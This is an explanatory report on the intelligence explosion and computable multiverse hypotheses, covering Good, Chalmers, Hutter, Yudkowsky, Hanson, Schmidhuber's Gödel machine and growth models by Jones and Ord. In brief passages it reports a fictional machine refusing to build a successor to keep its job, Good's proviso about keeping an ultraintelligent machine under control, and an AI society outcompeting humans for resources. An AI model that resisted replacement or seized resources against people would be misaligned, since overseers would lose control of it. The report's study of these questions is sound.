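# The intelligence explosion and the computable multiverse as premises for reasoning about the future

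## What are the two hypotheses, and what is it to use one as a premise?

The intelligence explosion is a hypothesis about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) improves, and the computable multiverse is a hypothesis about which universes exist. Both are speculative, and people use them as starting points for claims about the future.

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The hypothesis is that AI systems able to do AI research would cause one, because better systems would do more and better research, which would produce still better systems. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in the mid-1960s.

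The computable multiverse is the hypothesis that every universe whose history a computer program could generate exists, including ours. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave an early statement of it in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997). In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), the physicist Max Tegmark proposed a related but narrower idea, the computable universe hypothesis, which says that the structures that exist are those defined by computations that halt after a finite number of steps. Schmidhuber's programs produce a universe one moment after another, whereas Tegmark's computations define the relations that hold within a universe, including its whole history, and nobody has to run them for the universe to exist.

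### Computation and the length of a program

A computation turns an input into an output by following fixed rules, one step at a time. The rules can be very simple. Tegmark (2026), in *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*, built a language with only nine commands, each a single character. Its numbers are nested pairs built up from 0, which is a bare symbol. The number 1 is the pair (0, 0), 2 is the pair (0, 1), and the second half of each later pair is likewise the number just below it. The eight-character program jibjbfid subtracts one number from another. If the second number is zero, the program returns the first. Otherwise it lowers both numbers by one and applies itself to the results. Given 3 and 1, it goes to 2 and 0, then returns 2.

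A universal computer can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough time and memory. The standard model is the Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of instructions. Schmidhuber points out in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) that such a machine can emulate any known computer. Tegmark's small language is also universal, and he used it to write a program of only 195 characters that runs every other program in the language. The multiverse hypothesis relies on this idea. If the history of a universe is a string of symbols, with commas between successive states, then one universal machine with unlimited time could work through all programs and produce all the computable histories.

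Programs also let us measure how complicated a string is, by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, roughly "print 1 a million times". A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. A string can look random and still have a very short program. Schmidhuber gives the example of the second billion binary digits of pi.

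Few strings have programs much shorter than themselves. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> strings of a thousand binary digits (bits), but fewer than 2<sup>990</sup> programs shorter than 990 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. No general method can find the shortest program for any given string, so a person who has found a short program usually cannot tell whether a shorter one exists.

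The choice of language also matters, within limits. A program written for one universal machine can run on another if a translator is placed before it, and the translator has the same length whatever program follows. The shortest programs for the same output in two languages therefore differ in length by at most a fixed amount. That amount may be negligible for the history of a universe, but it can be much larger than a program of eight characters.

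### Credences, premises and conclusions

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks it probably won't rain tomorrow might have a credence of 0.3 in rain. Credences let us take a hypothesis seriously without believing it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), remarked that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having a hundred or so people think hard about it now. A reader can agree and still be 99% confident that no explosion will happen in that time.

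A premise is a statement that an argument takes as given in order to reach another statement, the conclusion. The conclusion follows from the premises if it could not be false while all of them were true. Whether it follows is a separate matter from whether the premises are true. Chalmers's own argument for an intelligence explosion is a clear specimen:

1. There will be AI at the human level before long.
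2. If there is AI at the human level, there will soon after be AI above it.
3. If there is AI above the human level, there will soon after be AI far above it, as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice.
4. So there will, before too long, be AI far above the human level.

"Before long" means roughly within centuries, and "soon after" within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build successors. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Chalmers wanted doubters to say which one, and he reported only partial success. Of the seven commentators he counted as wholehearted sceptics, three engaged with the argument in detail.

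Arguments are seldom laid out like this, and many need an auxiliary premise, an assumption beyond the one stated. Anyone who drops the proviso and concludes that such AI is coming has assumed that no defeater will intervene. A parody that a teacher put to Chalmers at a talk in Berkeley illustrates another auxiliary premise. A superteacher would be better than every existing teacher at everything teachers do, including training teachers, so it could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects that. The argument works only if a teacher who is 10% better can produce pupils who are themselves 10% better teachers, and Chalmers doubts that this holds even in ordinary cases. Good's argument needs the same kind of assumption about machines that design machines. The assumption may well be true of them, since a designer of software is not limited by the fixed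 capacity of a pupil's brain, but it needs its own defence.

People also rely on auxiliary premises when they draw conclusions from the hypothesis. One example is the forecast that an intelligence explosion would bring medical cures forward by decades. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group of 22 researchers from universities, institutes and AI companies, write that this could happen. But they add that even AI that is generally better than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators have rules to enforce. The forecast therefore also depends on a premise about laboratories and institutions, which a reader may doubt while accepting that an intelligence explosion will happen.

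### A causal claim and a claim about what exists

The intelligence explosion is a claim about causes and effects in the coming years or decades. In the mechanism that Chan and colleagues describe, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they become better and faster at research, and this workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it further. The claim can be that automated research *could* cause an explosion, that it *would*, or that an explosion *will* happen. The last is the strongest because it also requires that companies succeed in automating the research and that nobody stops them. Evidence that shows only that an explosion could happen does not support an argument that assumes one will.

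Chan and colleagues list data that would help test the intelligence explosion hypothesis, including the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, the pace of efficiency gains, and the extent to which computing power, data or slow experiments limit progress. If AI systems took over the research and a year's worth of progress at today's pace then took five weeks, as in one of the paper's model calculations, the hypothesis would have passed its test. Full automation followed by progress at the old pace would count heavily against it. The line between the two outcomes is still unclear, and Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet precisely defined the onset of an explosion.

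AI that helps to build AI is not enough to confirm the intelligence explosion hypothesis. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for all such cases, even those in which people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. The evidence also depends on the timescale. Chan and colleagues take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years, whereas Chalmers allowed centuries. Ten uneventful years would be strong evidence against a forecast of a few years, but would barely count against one that allows centuries.

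Events of this sort don't bear on the computable multiverse in the same way. If a program could generate what happens in the next ten years, then on this hypothesis it happens in some universe, and there are others with the same past in which it does not. But a discovery that physics does something no program could reproduce would matter, because it would exclude our own universe from the set of computable universes. Tegmark knew of no experiment whose outcome depended on uncomputable physics.

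To get from the multiverse to any expectation about the future, a reasoner needs a measure, a rule that assigns weights to universes or observers. Suppose that only three universes existed, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that an observer with a certain set of memories lived in the first two but not in the third. Asked which universe is theirs, the observer should discard the third and rescale the rest. Schmidhuber writes the general rule, an application of Bayes' theorem, in a form equivalent to

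$$P(x \mid \text{observer}) = \frac{P(x)}{\sum_{z\ \text{containing the observer}} P(z)}$$

where *P*(*x*) is the weight of universe *x* before the observer takes anything into account. For the first universe this gives 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, and for the second 0.375. If the sun goes out tomorrow in the second universe only, the observer's credence in that event should be 0.375. Now change the first two weights to 0.1 and 0.7. The same universes exist, with the same people in them, yet the credence in a dark morning rises to 0.875.

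The expectation therefore depends on the weights, which the statement that all these universes exist does not supply. A reasoner has to choose them, and cannot give every universe the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many computable universes and the weights would add up to infinity. One rule, the universal prior, gives more weight to data produced by shorter programs. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so a program of 10 bits counts eight times as much as one of 13. Schmidhuber's speed prior also penalises histories that take long to compute, which the universal prior does not. Schmidhuber derives from it a chance of at most one in eight that our universe will last eight times longer than it has lasted so far, unless its early states were unusually hard to compute. Tegmark also held that his multiverse could not be rigorously tested until the problem of finding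 the right measure was solved.

A reasoner's credence in the hypothesis is separate from these weights. For example, they might give the three-universe theory, with its first set of weights, a credence of 0.1. The theory then contributes 0.1 × 0.375, or about 0.04, to their overall credence that the sun will go out. The rest is 0.9 times their credence that the sun will go out if the theory is false.

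### Why neither hypothesis implies the other

AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up even if ours is the only universe, because the mechanism doesn't depend on other universes. If every computable universe exists, AI progress presumably accelerates in some of them and stalls in others, and we still wouldn't know which kind ours is.

Both hypotheses involve computation, which can make them look more closely related than they are. The logician Selmer Bringsjord had argued that human minds do something no Turing machine can do, and that AI can therefore never match them. In his reply, Chalmers doubted the claim about minds, but added that if natural processes in the brain have this power, engineers might build the same processes into an artificial system. On that view, an intelligence explosion could happen even in a universe that no program can generate. An explosion also wouldn't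 prove that there is a multiverse, even if the resulting machines simulated millions of worlds, because those would not be all the computable worlds and the simulations would be events within our own universe.

An argument that uses both hypotheses as premises is therefore open to the doubts about both. If someone has a credence of 0.5 in one and 0.2 in the other, their credence that both are true cannot consistently exceed 0.2, and it is 0.1 if neither hypothesis is evidence for or against the other.

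Both hypotheses appear in one short paper, Schmidhuber's *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!*, a 2012 reply to the article in which Chalmers first set out his argument. Schmidhuber responded to Good's argument with self-rewriting programs, in particular his Gödel machine, a design for a program that changes its own code once it has proved that the change will serve its goal. He responded to the question of simulated worlds with the set of all computable universes. He had already paired these ideas in his 1997 paper on computable universes, which also describes a learner that modifies its own way of learning. Chalmers counted him among four commentators who thought an explosion likely, but hesitated because working Gödel machines lagged far behind the theory, and he advised caution about researchers' bold claims for their own frameworks. His reservation applies only to the self-rewriting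 programs. A working Gödel machine would not be evidence for other universes, and a program that generates every universe would not help anyone build such a machine.

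## What did Good argue, and what do later authors mean by an intelligence explosion?

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is mostly about how brains and machines might store meaning, and the argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few of its sentences. They contain five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
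2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

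Step 3 needs the added premise that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, because the definition compares the machine only with people. A machine that surpasses every human designer can design something better than the best machine people can design. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can design something better than itself.

Step 4 requires much more, because an explosion needs the process to repeat and each improvement to make the next one at least as easy. Good did not state this assumption. Suppose that each machine builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% beyond the first one. Gains that shrink more slowly could still add up to a great deal, but they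 would take many more generations.

Good's steps also don't specify how long the improvement would take or why a machine would pursue it. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that this difficulty could be overcome, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. He may be right, but gradual improvement is very different from an explosion.

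The proviso about docility affects only step 5. A reader can accept that an explosion would happen and still deny that people could then stop inventing, because they might have to invent a way of controlling the machine. Chalmers quoted Good's passage at the start of his 2010 article but stopped just before the proviso. Good took the danger seriously. In 1959 he wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that machines designing better machines would cause an "explosion", and that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. In 1965 he suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist J. M. Keynes, but he added that it was uncertain whether this value would be positive or negative.

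Others had expected machines to overtake people before Good wrote about it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Good added an account of how this might happen, in which machines design their successors. He also thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but they did not. That failed forecast counts against his judgment of how hard the first machine would be to build, but not against steps 2 to 4, which concern what would happen once it existed.

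### How Chalmers repaired the argument

Chalmers's four-line argument goes from human-level AI to AI above that level, which he calls AI+, and then to AI far above it, which he calls AI++. Each of his premises fills a gap in Good's passage.

Chalmers started from the premise that there will be AI, which Good had only forecast, and gave two arguments for it. The first is that the brain is a machine, and that people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to the second argument that our own existence does not show that intelligence evolves easily, because even if it evolves extremely rarely, anyone who asks about it lives where it did evolve. In his reply, Chalmers accepted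 that such worries made it best to give the argument from evolution a secondary role.

The premise that AI will lead to AI+ explains why progress would not stop at the human level. Good had only remarked that if a machine could match ordinary human ability, one costing twice as much would fairly probably be ultraintelligent. Chalmers relied on what he called an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be either, because a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent than the brain it copies. But programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution can generally be improved. Chalmers thought that if the first human-level AI came from a method that was not extendible,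 that AI would probably help researchers find one that was.

Good's unstated step is part of the premise that leads from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers defended that premise with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis need not hold for all systems or forever. If far above the human level means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 successive increases of 10% are enough to reach it.

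The proviso "absent defeaters" allows for a machine that could do something but would not, like the reluctant machine in Good's story. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle, because people might choose not to build such systems, and the systems might see that creating successors was not in their interest.

Chalmers also tried to avoid assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. His argument can start from any ability that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. An explosion in programming ability would then bring an explosion only in the other abilities that rise with it. Chalmers found such a link more plausible for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy.

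Most of the uncertainty now lies in the proportionality thesis, and there is little evidence for it. Chalmers pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability seems to separate Turing from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. This shows that small differences in ability can have large effects on what people invent. But Turing did not design a better designer than himself, which is what the thesis requires. In his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers said that his argument might depend largely on this thesis and that he was mildly disappointed none of them had focused on it.

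The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last, the series approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had ruled this out by definition, since each system in his sequence had to exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. This definition makes the argument valid but leaves open whether such a sequence would exist. McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needed an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would find new methods for later steps.

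Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, gives one reason why increases might shrink. Suppose a program plans by checking every sequence of moves in a game with 30 choices at each turn. Looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much work, so a computer 900 times as fast sees only two moves further. If improving an AI system were like this, huge gains in speed would bring small gains in foresight. However, useful progress rarely requires an exhaustive search. Hutter (2012) observed in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that perfect chess by exhaustive search is not feasible in our universe, yet programs can keep getting closer to it. Complexity theory therefore makes a perfect AI designer implausible, but we cannot infer from it how quickly an imperfect one could improve.

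### Faster minds and better minds

Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster without thinking better. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument for a speed explosion in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and human-level AI systems take over the research that makes it double. After two years they run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite.

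Either kind of explosion could happen without the other. A company might run the same AI system a million times faster without making it any better at finding ideas, or build ever better systems that all run at the same speed. The two could also happen together. In Chalmers's example, each generation takes two years of the designers' own time and produces machines twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. In theory, infinitely many generations would then fit into four calendar years. Chalmers expected physical limits to stop the process long before that, but only after the machines were well beyond human ability.

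Speed alone might be enough for many practical purposes. Chalmers asked readers to imagine a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if its ideas were no better than theirs, it would be many levels beyond us. The distinction between speed and intelligence still matters for what a forecast measures. Ord points out that some recent models of an intelligence explosion track computational efficiency, which determines how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. He argues that they model an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet modelled intelligence itself.

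Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who agreed with most of Chalmers's analysis, doubted that "intelligence explosion" had a clear meaning. He imagined a society of software minds running on ever faster computers and asked who would notice the explosion. If the computers speed up the minds and their virtual surroundings at the same rate, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside can follow events for a while by replaying recordings in slow motion, but they eventually fall too far behind. They may see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants, each individual stays as limited as before. The society might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter saw no guarantee that this would continue without limit.

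Chalmers thought it more likely that people would notice. Software minds would probably have something unaccelerated to compare themselves with, and better algorithms would bring changes in kind as well as in speed. People outside would also feel the effects, perhaps as a brief period of interaction or perhaps as sudden death. Hutter's thought experiment shows that an explosion might be hard to recognise as one of *intelligence*, but a society that looks like noise could still use up the planet's resources. Hutter expected that a society which expanded by turning more and more matter into computers would eventually compete with people for resources and win.

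Hutter also doubted whether intelligence can grow without limit. It cannot in tic-tac-toe, because perfect play exists and is easy to find. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed a general measure that scores an agent between 0 and 1 by its average success at reaching goals in all possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, so real agents could approach that score but not reach it.

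A change of scale can make such bounded progress look explosive. Suppose perfect chess has an intelligence *I* of 1, and a program improves steadily from 0 towards 1 over one year. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), the same program scores 10 when *I* is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, and its score goes to infinity as the year ends. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible here, because a program at 0.999 is only slightly weaker than a perfect one.

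An upper limit on intelligence does not rule out an explosion if people are far below it. Hutter doubted that humans were already close to the limit, although he could not exclude it, and he added that a tiny advantage can decide a contest, as split seconds do in sport. Chalmers likewise thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought us near the limit. However, Hutter found an explosion implausible among software minds with fixed computing power, even if they improved their algorithms, though he gave no calculation. This directly challenges the idea of self-sustaining acceleration, which depends on better software making up for the lack of extra hardware.

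### Returns on thinking, and who gets them

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's missing step as a question about investment. He called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A machine can use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the returns are the additional intelligence that this work produces. The machine can then reinvest those gains.

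Suppose ten improvements enable a machine to find eight more, those eight enable it to find 6.4 more, and so on. The process dies out as the total approaches fifty. If ten improvements instead lead to twelve more, and the ratio holds, the total grows without limit. Both machines improve themselves, so showing that a machine can do this is not enough to show that an intelligence explosion will follow.

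Yudkowsky left open how large these returns are. He proposed that each side write down the curve of returns on investment it expects and state which assumptions the historical record would refute. He considered evidence that included past improvements in chess programs. His proposal makes the dispute easier to test, because someone who merely says that progress will "take off" or "slow down" has not committed to any curve. But past evidence may not settle the dispute, since machines have never done most of the reinvesting.

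Yudkowsky had already debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. They disagreed about whether generally intelligent AI systems would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly, an event they called "foom". Hanson objected that the gains would be spread over an economy. He expected many developers to contribute improvements and use one another's, so a single machine working on itself would struggle to outgrow everyone else.

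This is compatible with very rapid growth. Hutter quotes Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and about every fifteen years in the industrial era. Hanson argued that if machine intelligence caused another such jump, the economy might double every month or even every week. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about where the growth would take place. If thousands of firms shared improvements and together made a decade of AI progress in a year, there would be an intelligence explosion in this report's sense, but no single machine would be far ahead of the others. Good's steps don't show that the gains would stay with whoever made them, so an argument that an explosion would put one company or AI system in control needs that as an additional premise.

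Hanson also thought that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because human intelligence and culture are growing anyway and would eventually reach the same level. Chalmers replied that Hanson was ignoring timing. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, and at that rate they would rise 90 points in 300 years. He thought that might amount to AI+, but it would be nowhere near AI++.

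### Why a proof of self-improvement does not settle its pace

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a more precise answer to how a machine could improve itself. While it works on its ordinary task, it also searches through possible proofs, starting from axioms that describe its hardware, its code and its goal. When it finds a proof that a rewrite would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing the search, it makes the rewrite. The new code may replace any part of the machine, including the part that searches for proofs. The machine does not make a rewrite it cannot prove useful, even if the rewrite would be useful.

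Chalmers mentioned the design as a theoretical example of a system that could improve itself despite being below the human level. If it worked well enough, an intelligence explosion could begin before anyone had built human-level AI.

The proofs guarantee that each rewrite is worth making, but they do not set a minimum size for the gain or a maximum time for the search. A Gödel machine might need a year to find a rewrite that makes it 1% faster, two years to find another, and four years to find a third. After seven years of proven improvements, it would be about 3% faster, and the next step would take eight more years. Whether to expect an explosion therefore depends, as before, on returns, which here means how long the proofs take to find and how much each rewrite shortens the search for the next one.

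### One growth path under three definitions

By 2026 the term "intelligence explosion" had several definitions. Chalmers uses "singularity" for an intelligence explosion of Good's kind, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one until they are far beyond people. This report has so far used a definition based on pace rather than on mechanism and outcome, in line with Chan and colleagues: AI compresses years of advances into months or less.

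A stricter definition requires capability to go to infinity in a finite time. Hutter calls this an "intelligence singularity" and uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid increase far beyond the human level. On a graph of the singularity, capability rises towards a vertical asymptote at a fixed date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Researchers who use such curves generally mean that the curve would fit for a while and then stop fitting.

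Ord's own classification starts from exponential growth, in which capability rises by the same percentage in each period. He divides faster growth into singular growth, which has a vertical asymptote and so goes to infinity by some date, and growth without one. In some standard economic models, all growth faster than exponential is singular.

Ord mentions a path on which a measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability after twelve months is about 310 times its starting level. If the measure had previously doubled once a year, that is more than eight years' progress at the old pace, with nearly six of those years falling in the last six months. The path is therefore an intelligence explosion if the term means years of progress compressed into months. It is not one if the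 term requires capability to become infinite by a fixed date, because capability grows faster than exponentially but is still finite after any number of months.

On another path, the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, so capability goes to infinity at the end of month 24. Yet after 21 months it is only eight times its starting level, and it doesn't reach 256 times until about three days before the end. A curve with a vertical asymptote can therefore stay far below a curve without one for most of its course.

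The table adds two more paths. One is a steady speed-up to ten times the old pace, with no further acceleration. The other is an AI system that makes eight errors per thousand tasks, with that number falling by one each month, as it always has. The average number of tasks between errors rises from 125 to 1,000 in seven months and becomes infinite in the eighth, although the system's reliability rises only from 99.2% to 100%.

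| Imagined path | Years of progress in months? | Faster than exponential? | Infinite by a fixed date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth at ten times the old pace | Yes | No | No |
| Monthly growth of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doubling times of 12, 6, 3 months and so on | Yes, towards the end | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks between errors, with one error fewer each month | No | Yes | Yes |

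The last row adapts an example that Ord uses to warn about measures. He thinks the same problem affects the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

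The scale used to measure ability affects some definitions more than others. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in a program's rating is an exponential rise in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may not be on another. Taking logarithms does not remove a vertical asymptote, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit, but converting the scale to one that runs from 0 to 1 does. The definition in terms of compressed years does not depend on the scale if we ask when, at the old pace, a system of the same ability would have arrived. However, nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the acceleration.

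An objection to one kind of explosion may therefore not apply to another. Ord argues that infinite growth is harder to achieve than many models imply, because each round of improvement takes time, which limits how many rounds fit into a year. Someone could accept this and still expect a decade of AI progress in one year. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers, even if the shape of the growth curve did not change.

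## Under what conditions would self-improving AI keep accelerating?

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would follow once machines could design better machines. Better AI systems add to the labour available for AI research, but each further improvement tends to be harder to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. Economists have a standard equation for the rising difficulty, and several authors have adapted it to AI by letting AI supply the labour.

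### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. If *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of researchers, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is the rate at which technology improves, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

In Jones's model, the exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them repeat each other's work or lose time coordinating.

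The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, that percentage falls by about a quarter each time technology doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of AI researchers, who have already removed duplicated text from their training data and cannot make the same gain twice.

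With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore slows down. Jones explained that it had not slowed because technology had also allowed the population to grow. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the number of researchers has to rise by about 59% each time technology doubles to keep the percentage growth rate constant.

### When AI supplies the labour

To apply the equation to AI, let *A* be the amount of research labour that AI supplies per unit of computing power. If AI does all the research, then *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power devoted to it. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation and holds *C* fixed:

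$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as AI improves. If they are equal, it stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. A company with more chips would progress faster, but the number of chips does not affect which of these three cases applies.

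For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, growth stays constant if the workforce rises by 59% with each doubling of *A*. When AI does the research, each doubling of *A* doubles the workforce, a rise of 100%, so growth speeds up. If λ is instead 0.4 and β is 0.6, the workforce would have to rise by 183% to keep growth constant, but it still rises by only 100%, so growth slows down.

Each doubling of *A* takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before, which is about 0.87 when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes a little over ten months and the eleventh takes three months. Because the times shrink by a constant fraction, infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years, at which point *A* would be infinite.

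With the values swapped, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. The first ten doublings take about 20 years, compared with less than six in the accelerating case, and the eleventh takes four years. AI still improves without limit, but only roughly in proportion to the fifth power of time.

This curve, too, would stop fitting before it reached infinity. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems must be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes how, in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but in October 2026 the actual population was far below it.

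### Two quantities called *r*

Papers on this subject use *r* for different things. Ord's *r* is the exponent 1 + λ − β. Chan and colleagues use *r* for the returns to research effort, which their supplement defines as λ/β. Both quantities are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values generally differ.

| λ | β | Exponent 1 + λ − β | Ratio λ/β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
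|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.15 |

The first two rows have the same ratio, but the doublings shorten more slowly in the second. The ratio therefore determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply.

Researchers often prefer the ratio because they can estimate it from history. When technology grows at a steady percentage rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of the research workforce. A ratio of 1.5 means that technology has doubled one and a half times for each doubling of the workforce. The estimate depends on what counts as research effort. Chan and colleagues count only labour because they want to know what would happen if computing power stayed roughly constant. They note that *r* would be higher if it counted increases in every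 input.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this inference from historical growth rates the conventional one. It objects that research may not divide among ever more workers as easily as the model assumes. λ allows for some loss from working in parallel, but the equation holds it constant however large the workforce becomes. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have checked models of this type against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

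The substitution *L* = *C* × *A* also assumes that better AI is equivalent to more AI. This is reasonable if an improvement lets a given system run on less compute, because the same chips can then run more copies. But other improvements make training more efficient, so a company gets a more capable system rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues apply the equation to this case by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could be too pessimistic, since one genius may achieve what any number of mediocre researchers cannot. Tadepalli objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

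### Acceleration without an asymptote

In the equations above, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a fixed date. Ord shows that this follows from the choice of a power of *A*, and that other formulas behave differently. His example is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \log A$$

The percentage growth rate is now log *A*, which rises without limit, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. But log *A* rises only by a fixed amount each time *A* doubles, so the doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so *A* is finite at every date. The first four doublings take about twice as long as the first, and the first 12,000 take almost ten times as long. *A* still grows extremely fast. If it rises from 10 to 100 in one period, it reaches 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the one after that.

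AI research might follow this formula if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total grew, because they could use one another's results. Ord finds this plausible but adds that duplicated effort or rising difficulty could easily prevent this. Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting a technological singularity, had earlier preferred the same formula because it does not imply infinite knowledge in a finite world.

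Ord's other result relies less on choosing the right formula. A differential equation assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and each trip adds the square of *A* to its current value. After the first five trips, *A* is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. In the corresponding differential equation, *A* reaches infinity in the time the first trip takes. But if every trip takes the same time, *A* is finite after any number of trips, as it is under any other rule that adds a finite amount each time.

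To reach infinity by a fixed date, the system has to go through infinitely many generations before then, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to be finite. The total is finite if each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's story of computers that speed up their own designers, but not if the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on. If this condition holds, the size of each improvement hardly matters, because even adding 1 to *A* in every generation sends it to infinity.

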